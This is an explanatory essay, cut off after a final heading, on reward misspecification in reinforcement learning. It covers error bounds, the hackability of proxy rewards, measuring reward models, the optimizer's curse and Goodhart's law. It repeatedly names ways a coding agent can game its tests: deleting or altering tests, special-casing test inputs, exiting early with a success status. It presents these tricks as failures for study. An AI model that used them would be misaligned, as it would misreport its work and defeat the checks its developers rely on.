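# Reward specification uncertainty and the limits of error bounds in reinforcement learning

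## Rewards as proxies and the kinds of uncertainty about them

In reinforcement learning, a computer system is trained by trying out behaviour, receiving a number called the reward for the result, and shifting towards behaviour that scores higher. Developers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way, and in nearly every case the reward only approximates what they want. The reward used in training is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that would score behaviour exactly as the developer wishes, and usually nobody has written it down.

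Coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit a software project on their own, are a convenient example. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how a developer builds a training task by taking a bug report from a public project, resetting the project to its state before the fix, and collecting tests that fail at that point and pass once the fix is in. The agent works from the report and the old code without seeing the tests. When it finishes, the tests run on its version of the project, and it earns the reward if they pass. The developer wants a correct fix, but the agent can also earn the reward by deleting or altering tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success status.

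Even without such tricks, code that passes the tests is often not what people want. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, examined patches that agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of this type. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor would, so the figure reflects the shortcomings of the tests more than the limits of the agents.

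A careful developer knows that her tests are imperfect. She might set an *error bound*, a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, and give up some performance as a *conservative margin*, so that the result stays acceptable if the proxy is wrong by that much. Whether this makes her safe depends on which errors the bound covers.

### States, policies and returns

A *state* is the situation at one moment. For the coding agent, it includes the contents of the project and whatever the agent has read so far. An *action* is the next thing the agent does, such as opening a file. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy. A policy may be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, or stochastic, meaning it can randomise.

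The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

It helps to separate what a policy does from what the developer pays for. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π, written d(s, a), records how often the policy is in state s and takes action a, with each later step discounted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the name "discounted visit counts" for the same thing. The expected return J of the policy is then

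J(π) = Σ d(s, a) × R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action and R is the reward. The formula is linear. If the occupancy of a policy lies halfway between those of two others, so does its return.

In a toy version of the coding case, with invented numbers, the agent makes one decision, whether to hand in a full fix, a narrow patch that works only on the test inputs, or nothing. Its occupancy measure is therefore three probabilities, one for each option. The true rewards are 1 for the full fix, 0.3 for the narrow patch and 0 for nothing. The tests give 1, 1 and 0 respectively.

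### Where rewards come from

Some rewards are formulas that a developer writes by hand. Skalse and colleagues describe a racing game in which the trained boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, because the formula counted power-ups.

When nobody can write a formula for the reward, developers learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, so that differences in score predict people's choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the weakness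 of this method to compressing many people's context-dependent judgements into one number. If an authoritative tone or neat formatting often won approval, it can raise that number by itself. If an AI judge replaces the people, the reward also misses what the judge misses.

Automatic graders such as unit tests or checkers of mathematical answers are narrow, although they look more objective. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models validate a test suite for training: it must fail on the buggy project and pass on the project with the official fix. This checks the grader on only two versions of the code. Nobody has checked the scores it gives to other patches an agent might write, so it may pass a wrong patch or fail a correct one.

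Finding the mismatches in advance is hard. The Qwen Team built an AI judge that explores a project and decides whether the tests match the written instruction. Measured against human labels, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 100 is perfect) was 75 to 81, depending on the set-up. It scored 91 to 95 on the easier task of judging whether the instruction was clear. The team thinks most existing graders have one of three weaknesses: tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but cover only a small part of what people want; language-model judges cover more, but a stronger model can game them; and expert review does not scale.

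### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists distinguish several kinds of uncertainty. In his Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, Hansen (2013) separated risk within a model, ambiguity about which model in a family is correct, and misspecification of the whole family. Formenti (2026) gives similar, compact definitions in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. Both discuss probability models of the world, but the same scheme sorts the developer's doubts about her tests when candidate reward functions replace the models.

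*Risk* is uncertainty with known odds. Suppose one test depends on timing and rejects a correct patch once in fifty runs. The developer cannot tell which run will go wrong, but she can compute the average effect and allow for it.

*Ambiguity* means that she has several candidate rewards and assumes one of them is right, but does not know how likely each one is. The maintainers might want only that the bug disappears, or they might also mind a loss of speed or a departure from the house style, which makes three candidates. Formenti illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone who bets on black knows only that the chance of winning is between 0 and two thirds.

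*Misspecification* means that none of the candidate rewards is right. For example, the maintainers may care whether the patch works on inputs outside the tests, and all three of the developer's candidates may omit this. Her *hypothesis class* is the set of rewards she treats as possible. A *specification gap* is a kind of behaviour on which the proxy and the true reward differ and which her account of possible errors omits.

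More evidence helps with ambiguity, but it may not help with misspecification in the same way. On Formenti's reading, a person who faces ambiguity expects that enough of the right information would settle her on one of her candidates. Under misspecification, she need not expect this. The same distinction applies to methods that put probabilities on candidates. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) treat doubt about the probabilities assigned to the models separately from doubt about the models themselves.

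A stated interval normally covers ambiguity, plus any risk to which the developer has assigned probabilities. Suppose she states that the test score of any patch is within 0.1 of its true reward. Every reward function within that band is a candidate, and she claims that the true one is among them. She may have good grounds for this, because if her present agent only ever submits full fixes or nothing, reviewers can grade hundreds of its patches and find no error. But they would never have seen the narrow patch, on which the tests are wrong by 0.7. Doubling the interval to 0.2 would still not cover that error.

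Planning for the worst case does not remove the difficulty if the worst case ranges over the candidates alone. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, make this exact. In the most tractable form of their rule, a decision-maker values an option by the minimum, over all probability models p, of

expected utility under p + λ × (KL divergence of p from the nearest model she has posited).

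The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets how heavily she discounts models outside her own set, with a small λ meaning that she takes them seriously. As λ goes to infinity, she ignores the outside models and considers only the ordinary worst case over the posited set. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call such a person "misspecification neutral". She may be very cautious about her candidates, but she gives no weight to the possibility that all of them are wrong. A finite λ protects best against models close to the posited ones and still gives little weight to a true reward that is far from every candidate.

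The line between ambiguity and misspecification can seem artificial, since a developer can always enlarge her set of reward functions until it contains the true one. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), a paper in mathematical finance, acknowledges that the distinction may look artificial but keeps it as a working convention. It uses "ambiguity" for a restricted family of models, often one with a few parameters, and "misspecification" for a much more varied range of departures. For rewards, enlarging the set can also make the worst case useless for comparing policies. If the set contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1, the worst-case return of every policy is −1/(1 − γ), because the discounted visits of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ). The worst case then no longer favours any policy over another, so a useful hypothesis class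 has to exclude some reward functions.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy and does poorly on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition, which concerns pairs of reward functions. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

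J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. Either return may stay the same while the other changes.

If the agent in the toy case can use only its three deterministic policies, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. The full fix and the narrow patch tie on the tests, and both beat handing in nothing on the tests and in true reward. If the agent can also randomise, the pair becomes hackable, although neither reward has changed. For example, policy A hands in a full fix 80 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, which on average earns 0.8 both on the tests and in true reward. Policy B always hands in the narrow patch, which earns 1 on the tests and 0.3 in true reward. Moving from A to B therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the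 true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is almost always hackable. Over the set of all stochastic policies, the only exceptions are when either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same return, or when the two rank all policies identically. (The abstract mentions only the first exception, but the theorem includes both.) A proxy that gives every policy the same return provides no training signal, and one that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does leaves no mismatch to worry about.

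The reason is linearity. Start from a policy that gives every action some probability, so that its occupancy measure can shift slightly in any direction the environment permits. If it shifts by a small vector v, each return changes by the dot product of v with the reward. Write a and b for the parts of the true and the proxy reward that lie along permitted directions; the remaining parts add the same constant to every policy. Let θ be the angle between a and b, and take a small step along

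v = a/|a| − b/|b|.

The true return then rises in proportion to |a|(1 − cos θ), and the proxy return falls in proportion to |b|(1 − cos θ). The reverse step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step exists unless a or b is zero, or θ is zero, which are the theorem's two exceptions.

The full proof needs a further argument, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their occupancies. In a corridor, an even mixture of "always left" and "always right" picks one direction at random at the start and keeps to it, whereas a policy with averaged action probabilities picks again at every step and often turns back. Skalse and colleagues show that a small open region of policies still corresponds to an open region of occupancies, so a small enough move along v stays inside that region.

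The result still holds if one considers only policies within a fixed distance of the best return, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets contains an open region. For a finite set of policies, however, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the occupancies do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to correct the original theorem. A developer still needs to know the true reward to tell whether her own proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose proxy reward is 1 for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable over the robot's deterministic choices. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the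 kitchen but is truly worth less.

The argument from linearity does not depend on the size of θ, so a slightly wrong proxy is hackable, just as a badly wrong one is. This makes hackability a poor guide to danger. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true one, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable pair also does not guarantee that hacking will occur. They suggest a looser definition that ignores any reversal in which the true return falls by less than some ε, so that hackability depends on the size of the loss.

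Later work starts from quantitative measures. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with a *reference policy*, the trusted behaviour from which training departs. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as the case where the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the 2022 one.

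In the toy case, suppose the reference policy submits a full fix half the time and nothing otherwise. The tests and the true reward agree perfectly on everything it does, so their correlation is 1. Training on the tests can still produce a policy that submits the narrow patch, which ties with the full fix for the highest score. The true return then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which counts as hacking. If the reference policy had fixed only one bug in five, the same narrow patch would count as an improvement. In both cases, the agent's true return is 0.7 below that of the best available policy. This shortfall is called the *regret*, and an error bound is useful to the developer to the extent that it lets her cap the regret before training.

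## What an error bound on the reward guarantees

The strongest error bound a developer could state is *uniform*, meaning that the proxy reward lies within ε of the true reward for every state and action. If ε is small, she can cap the regret before training starts. Almost every such proxy is still hackable, but the bound limits how much hacking can reduce the true return.

### A limit on the error everywhere

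Langlois worked out the cap in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.) Write J for the true return and Ĵ for the proxy return, π* for the policy with the highest true return, and π̂ for the policy that training produces. Adding and subtracting the proxy returns of both policies splits the regret into three differences:

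J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The left-hand bracket is the amount by which the proxy undervalues the best policy, and the right-hand bracket is the amount by which it overvalues the trained one. Langlois measures return as the average reward per step, so each of these brackets is a weighted average of errors smaller than ε and must also be smaller than ε. The middle bracket is the best policy's return on the proxy minus the trained policy's, which cannot be positive if training has found the policy that scores highest on the proxy. In that case, the regret is less than 2ε per step.

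For a discounted sum, any policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the cap becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024) use the same three-way split in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They bound the error in a single policy's value, which is at most ε/(1 − γ) when only the reward is wrong, and then double that bound to compare the trained policy with the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100 and the developer loses at most 2.

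In general, the cap on the loss cannot be any smaller. Suppose one routine truly earns 0.52 per step and another earns 0.50, but the proxy gives both 0.51. Training may settle on the worse routine, which loses 0.02 per step, or 2 over a 100-step run.

On the other hand, the cap can be far too cautious, because only the spread of the errors matters. If a proxy overpays every action by 5 and all runs last equally long, it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, although ε is at least 5. This matters for reward models. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so human comparisons never settle whether the answers to a prompt should score around 0 or around 100. A sensible bound for a reward model therefore limits the error in the differences between answers to the same prompt. (Another kind of bound limits the angle between the two rewards, which leads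 to methods of worst-case planning.)

A loss of 2 in 100 is small only if good policies have returns much larger than 2. Many tasks give a reward only once, at the end. Suppose the true reward is 1 for finishing a job and 0 for everything else, and the proxy gives 0.01 too much for each idle step and 0.01 too little for finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that idles forever gets a proxy return of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, while an agent that finishes immediately gets 0.99. The policy with the highest proxy return therefore never does the job. The reward error stays within the uniform bound of 0.01 and the loss stays under the cap of 2, but the agent loses the entire true return of 1 that was available.

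The cap also assumes that the developer has the rest of the environment right. A commenter on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* objected that the result requires a known, correct model of the system and the absence of adversarial pressure. Lobel and Parr's formula shows how much the first condition matters. They let the probabilities of the next state be wrong too, by at most ε_T in total absolute difference, and prove that the value of a policy can then be off by as much as

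1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

If ε_T is 0.01, the simulator sends half a per cent of the probability to the wrong next states. With ε and γ as before, the value of each policy may then be off by about 34, and the cap on the regret rises from 2 to about 68 out of 100. The older version of the lemma gives a cap of 101, more than the whole scale. A developer who trains a robot in simulation can therefore have a tight bound on the reward error but almost no guarantee on the regret.

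### Errors that matter only in one direction

A uniform bound is stronger than the derivation requires. The regret stays small if the proxy neither greatly undervalues the best policy's behaviour nor greatly overvalues the trained policy's behaviour. Both conditions concern the average error over the states and actions that the relevant policy visits. Elsewhere, the proxy may be wrong by any amount, as long as the errors do not change which policy training finds.

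In the toy coding case, the tests score the full fix correctly and score the narrow patch 0.7 too high, so both get the same proxy reward. If training settles on the narrow patch, the three brackets are 0, 0 and 0.7, and all of the regret comes from the error in the narrow patch's score.

Langlois gives an example that separates harmless errors from harmful ones. The states are the points of a line, and the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else. A proxy reward is 1 at the point 0.999 and 0 everywhere else. A policy that maximises the proxy goes to 0.999 and gets no true reward. Although the rewarded point has moved by only 0.001, the error in the reward is as large as it could be, because the proxy is off by 1 at both points.

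Another proxy assigns a reward of 0.999 at the point 1, 0.001 at the point 0.999, and −10 at the point 2. Its worst error is 10, so the uniform bound is useless. Yet the policy that maximises this proxy goes to the point 1 and loses no true reward. The large error is an underestimate at a point the best policy does not visit, and the proxy underestimates the reward at the point 1 by only 0.001.

A developer who gives slightly wrong weights to the right things should lose little of the true reward, while one who puts a high value on the wrong thing may lose all of it. For a coding agent, a reward of 0.9 instead of 1 for a full fix is a wrong weight. Rewarding passing tests when the maintainers want a bug removed puts value on the wrong thing, even though the two coincide in nearly every patch that people write. When the true reward is sparse, most of the developer's work is deciding what to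 reward, and ε can be small only if she has already decided correctly.

She may not be able to check both conditions, because she does not know the best policy and so may not be able to tell whether the proxy undervalues it. Langlois points out that the derivation works for any comparison policy. If she uses the behaviour of a skilled human instead, she can record what the person does, grade it and compare the grades with the proxy. This gives a weaker but still useful guarantee that the trained policy will be at most slightly worse than the person, and it may be better.

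Overvaluation along the trained policy is harder to check because that policy does not exist before training. It depends on the proxy, and training moves it towards states and actions where the proxy is high, whether because they are truly good or because the proxy is wrong about them. A sample from her present agent that shows no errors therefore does not rule out overvaluation along the trained policy.

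*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves a related decomposition for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, with one term for the error along the best policy and another for the error along the trained policy. The best policy does not depend on the dataset, so unbiased errors along it average to zero across possible datasets. The trained policy comes from the same data as the errors, so it tends to choose actions whose estimates happened to be too high, as in any selection among noisy estimates.

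The check becomes feasible after training, when the developer can sample runs from the finished policy and have people grade them. But if she finds that the proxy overestimates the reward, corrects it and trains again, she gets a different policy and has to repeat the check. Langlois sketches a loop of this kind, in which the developer fits a reward that does not underestimate a set of graded human demonstrations, trains a policy on it, lowers the reward for that policy's behaviour without underestimating the demonstrations, and repeats. If the loop converges, the policy does no worse than the human. He offers the proposal only as an illustration and calls it "very flawed". It needs exact grades for the demonstrations and a reward function flexible enough to distinguish them from the policy's behaviour.

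The asymmetry suggests that the developer should set the proxy low wherever she has no evidence. An underestimate there does harm only if the best policy would have gone there, and she can treat that possible loss as her conservative margin.

### Small average error

Developers rarely have either kind of bound. They usually have an average error, which they get by collecting some behaviour, grading it, and measuring how far the proxy was from the grades. Abram Demski, commenting on Langlois's post, thought uniform bounds were unrealistic in many cases. He expected something closer to a low average error over, for example, the plans that people might think up, with very large errors in a few cases where the proxy rates a bad plan highly.

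Suppose there are 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the proxy is off by at most 0.1. The remaining plan has a true value of −5 and a proxy value of +5. The mean error is at most

(999 × 0.1 + 10)/1,000 = 0.1099,

or about 0.11 on a scale where ordinary plans range from 0 to 1. No other plan can score above 1.1 on the proxy, so an agent that maximises the proxy picks the bad plan. If the best plan is truly worth 1, the regret is 6.

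The developer could correctly state a uniform bound of ε = 10 for this proxy, which caps the regret at 20. The best and worst plans differ by at most 6 in true value, so she learns nothing from the cap. A spot check would probably not help either. A reviewer who grades 100 of the 1,000 plans at random misses the bad one nine times out of ten and then reports an average error of at most 0.1.

The average does guarantee something about an agent that chooses plans in roughly the way the test set did. An agent that picks at random suffers an expected error of at most 0.11. To see how the guarantee weakens as the agent departs from the test distribution, let ε² now stand for the mean squared error under a reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected error under another policy π is at most

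√(C × ε²), where C is the average, over the choices of π, of (probability under π)/(probability under the reference policy).

C measures *coverage*. It is 1 if the two policies are the same, and it grows as π concentrates on things the reference policy rarely does. In the example, the mean squared error is (999 × 0.01 + 100)/1,000, again about 0.11. An agent that always picks one particular plan has C = 1,000, which gives a limit of √110, or about 10.5. The actual error on the bad plan is 10, so the inequality is nearly exact here, but it is of almost no use to the developer.

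Using the proxy more cleverly does not, in general, avoid this problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for methods that sample answers from a language model and use an imperfect reward model to choose among them. For any such method, there are cases in which its regret against a good comparison policy is at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), where C now measures how well the language model covers the comparison policy. More computation does not remove this lower bound, because the method still lacks information about the true reward.

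Simple maximisation can do much worse than the floor. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which coverage is good and the regret still grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors. With the 1,000 plans, a best-of-10 agent that samples at random with replacement draws the bad plan 1 per cent of the time. A best-of-1,000 agent draws it 63 per cent of the time and chooses it whenever it does. The proxy's average error is the same for both agents.

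*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves a similar result for rewards learned from human comparisons. Maximising the best-fitting reward can produce a policy that fails, while maximising a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward produces a nearly optimal policy if the comparisons cover the right behaviour.

### When rare errors do little harm

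The 1,000-plan example assumes an agent that can find the maximum of the proxy. Real training moves a policy in small steps from its starting point, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this can make rare errors harmless. They analyse policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, in which each output influences an update in proportion to its current probability. If the proxy is wrong only about outputs that the starting policy almost never produces, then for a limited time training on the proxy leads to nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The proof covers a simplified setting with a single prompt, a simple form of policy and exact gradients.

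How rare the outputs must be depends on how long training lasts. The guarantee requires their starting probability to be below

2η/(Δ × e^(10B²T)),

where η is the permitted gap between the two policies (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs), Δ is the largest reward error, B bounds the size of the features that describe an output, and T is the training time in the idealised units of the proof. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and η = 0.05, training up to T = 1 is safe if the faulty outputs start with a probability below about 2 in a million. For T = 2, the limit is about 1 in 10 billion. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so real training may tolerate more. Even so, a low average error supports a short run of training far better than a long one.

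Shang and colleagues also show that some reward errors help. Under policy-gradient training, a policy can stall for a very long time around a mediocre output if that output starts out more probable than the best one. A proxy that gives the mediocre output too little reward steers the policy away from it. In one experiment, they trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as beginning the answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each constraint could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success let it learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked as well or better. These results concern the middle bracket of the regret, which the uniform bound sets to zero by assuming that training finds the maximum. A more accurate proxy shrinks the two outer brackets, but training may still leave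 the policy far from the proxy's maximum.

### What a developer can measure

A developer can measure a reward model's average error. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard procedure, *split conformal prediction*, that uses held-out data to construct an interval with guaranteed coverage. To apply it, the developer fits the reward model on half of her graded answers and computes its errors on the other half. For 95 per cent coverage, she finds an error size that about 95 per cent of these held-out errors do not exceed, and extends a band by that amount on either side of every score. The grade of a new answer from the same source then falls inside the band at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of answers.

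The guarantee holds on average over new answers, so all the failures may fall on one kind of answer. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95 per cent of patients but for none under the age of 25. A band that is reliable for each individual input would be preferable. But earlier work, which they restate, proves that without assumptions about the distribution, such a band is useless when inputs vary continuously, because its expected width must be infinite at almost every input.

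They also considered a weaker requirement, 95 per cent coverage within every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. Essentially no method does better than the ordinary one with its permitted failure rate multiplied by δ. Protecting groups as rare as 1 in 1,000 means lowering that rate from 5 per cent to 0.005 per cent. The split method then needs about 20,000 held-out grades to give a finite band. The answers must also still come from the same source as the test data, and training changes how the answers are produced.

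For a short, fixed list of options, the developer can measure a uniform bound by grading every item. Grading all 1,000 plans would expose the bad one. She cannot grade every program that a coding agent might write, so a uniform bound for the agent always depends on an assumption, for instance that similar programs have similar errors. That assumption fails for both the narrow patch and Langlois's point at 0.999. She can measure overvaluation along a trained policy once she has the policy, and undervaluation along a human's behaviour once she has recorded it. For a policy she has not yet trained, she has to assume a limit on overvaluation, and her reasons for believing that limit are also assumptions. In all these measurements she treats the graders' verdicts as the true reward, so she cannot detect an error that the graders share with the proxy.

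Most published figures for reward models are for *accuracy*, an even weaker measure than average error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of output pairs that the model puts in the same order as the true reward. If the proxy in the 1,000-plan example orders the 999 ordinary plans perfectly but puts the worst plan at the top, it misorders only the 999 pairs that include that plan. There are 499,500 pairs in total, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent.

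Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy tends to produce, and that a much less accurate model can then do better. They also warn that accuracy on a public benchmark may mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those the policy writes during training.

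In experiments too, a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the result of training. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the gain with a separate reward model, which they treated as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy adjusted to ignore harmless mistakes. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently raise the correlation, so rare errors were probably not the main reason it was low in these fairly short runs. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.366 on one benchmark for reward models that write out their reasoning. Their accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 per cent, and a range that narrow would weaken any correlation. A stricter score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947.

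Reward models with similar accuracy can also fail in different ways. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive link between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, but models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, reward models that scored higher on the RewardBench benchmark did not always lead to better chat performance. Policies trained on a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

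High held-out accuracy is thus evidence that a reward model ranks answers similar to those in the test set roughly as the graders do. Measuring accuracy helps a developer reject a model that has learned little, and high accuracy supports light selection among similar answers. But the developer cannot use it to determine ε in the bound 2ε/(1 − γ).

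## Why optimisation finds the errors

A developer can measure her proxy's average error on a sample of answers, but training favours the answers that the proxy scores highest. Overrated answers are more common among these than among answers in general, even if the proxy is just as likely to underrate an answer as to overrate it.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect among analysts who rank business options by estimated value. In their example, three options are each worth 0, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore get, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

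The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 100 options of equal true value, the highest estimate is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Suppose the developer puts a 95 per cent interval of ±1.96 around every estimate. For any option she names in advance, the interval contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. For the winner, it fails whenever the highest estimate is more than 1.96 above the truth. A single estimate stays below that line with probability 0.975, and all 100 do so with probability 0.975 to the power 100, which is about 8 per cent. The winner's interval therefore misses the truth

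1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

of the time, although she calculated every interval correctly.

Companies have the same problem when they test product changes on randomly chosen users and launch the changes that seem to work. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the experiments selected for launch often have inflated effect estimates and invalid confidence intervals.

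An option's estimate can be inflated even when choosing that option is not a mistake. In the 100-option case, the developer loses nothing by taking the winner, because all the options are equally good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. The size of the overestimate also depends on how far apart the options' true values are. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (corrected from 0.22) and the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

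Choices get worse when some estimates are noisier than others. A noisier estimate is more likely to be the highest by luck, so picking the highest score favours the options that the proxy scores least reliably. For a reward model, these may well be the answers least like its training data.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge by Bayes' rule before choosing. Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the errors are independent and normal with variance σ². The revised estimate is then

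m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

The fraction in square brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards m. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. If all the options are equally good, τ² is 0 and every revised estimate correctly equals m.

If τ and σ are both 1, the fraction is one half. The best of 100 estimates then averages about 3.5 above m, and shrinkage reduces this to about 1.8. That option's true value also averages about 1.8 above m, so the bias is gone. A 95 per cent interval around the revised estimate, now ±1.39, is as reliable for the winner as for any other option, because the calculation already accounts for the estimates the developer used to choose.

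Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first. With m = 0 and τ = 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.2, so the option with the lower score has the higher expected value.

All of this depends on the error model being right. Suppose the developer believes that σ is 0.5 when it is 1. She multiplies by 0.8 instead of 0.5, values the winner at about 2.8 and states an interval from about 2.0 to 3.7, which excludes the average true value of 1.8. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that explains the method, quotes Smith and Winkler's condition that one must understand the uncertainty in both the estimates and the true values. A commenter on the post objected that the corrected figures still depend on prior judgements of this kind, and at worst hide old mistakes.

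A developer can estimate σ from graded answers. But if none of those answers is a narrow patch, she will shrink the test scores very little, and her revised estimate for a narrow patch will be nearly as wrong as its raw score.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Random noise is one of several reasons a measure can fail under optimisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

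*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidate may not be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to beat, with the advice "just use Bayes". An interval can represent this effect if the developer uses the right noise distribution and allows for selection.

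In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. An engineer who fits a curve to readings near the ground has no warning of that change, even if the interval around her curve is correct. She could widen the interval as she gets further from her data, but she would have to guess how fast.

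*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure and so breaks its link with the goal. If a teacher raises her pupils' marks by altering the records, the pupils learn nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if she understands perfectly how marks relate to learning. An interval based on ordinary marks describes how well marks track learning when nobody tampers with them. To cover tampering, it would have to describe what happens under each possible intervention.

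*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second actor with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to kill them. Before the offer, the number of dead cobras might have closely tracked the success of hunting, and an interval based on that record would have been narrow. To still hold after the offer, the error bound would have to be uniform, covering everything the breeders could do.

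Like the cobra breeders, a coding agent that deletes failing tests is rewarded for changing something the developer had assumed would stay fixed.

### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

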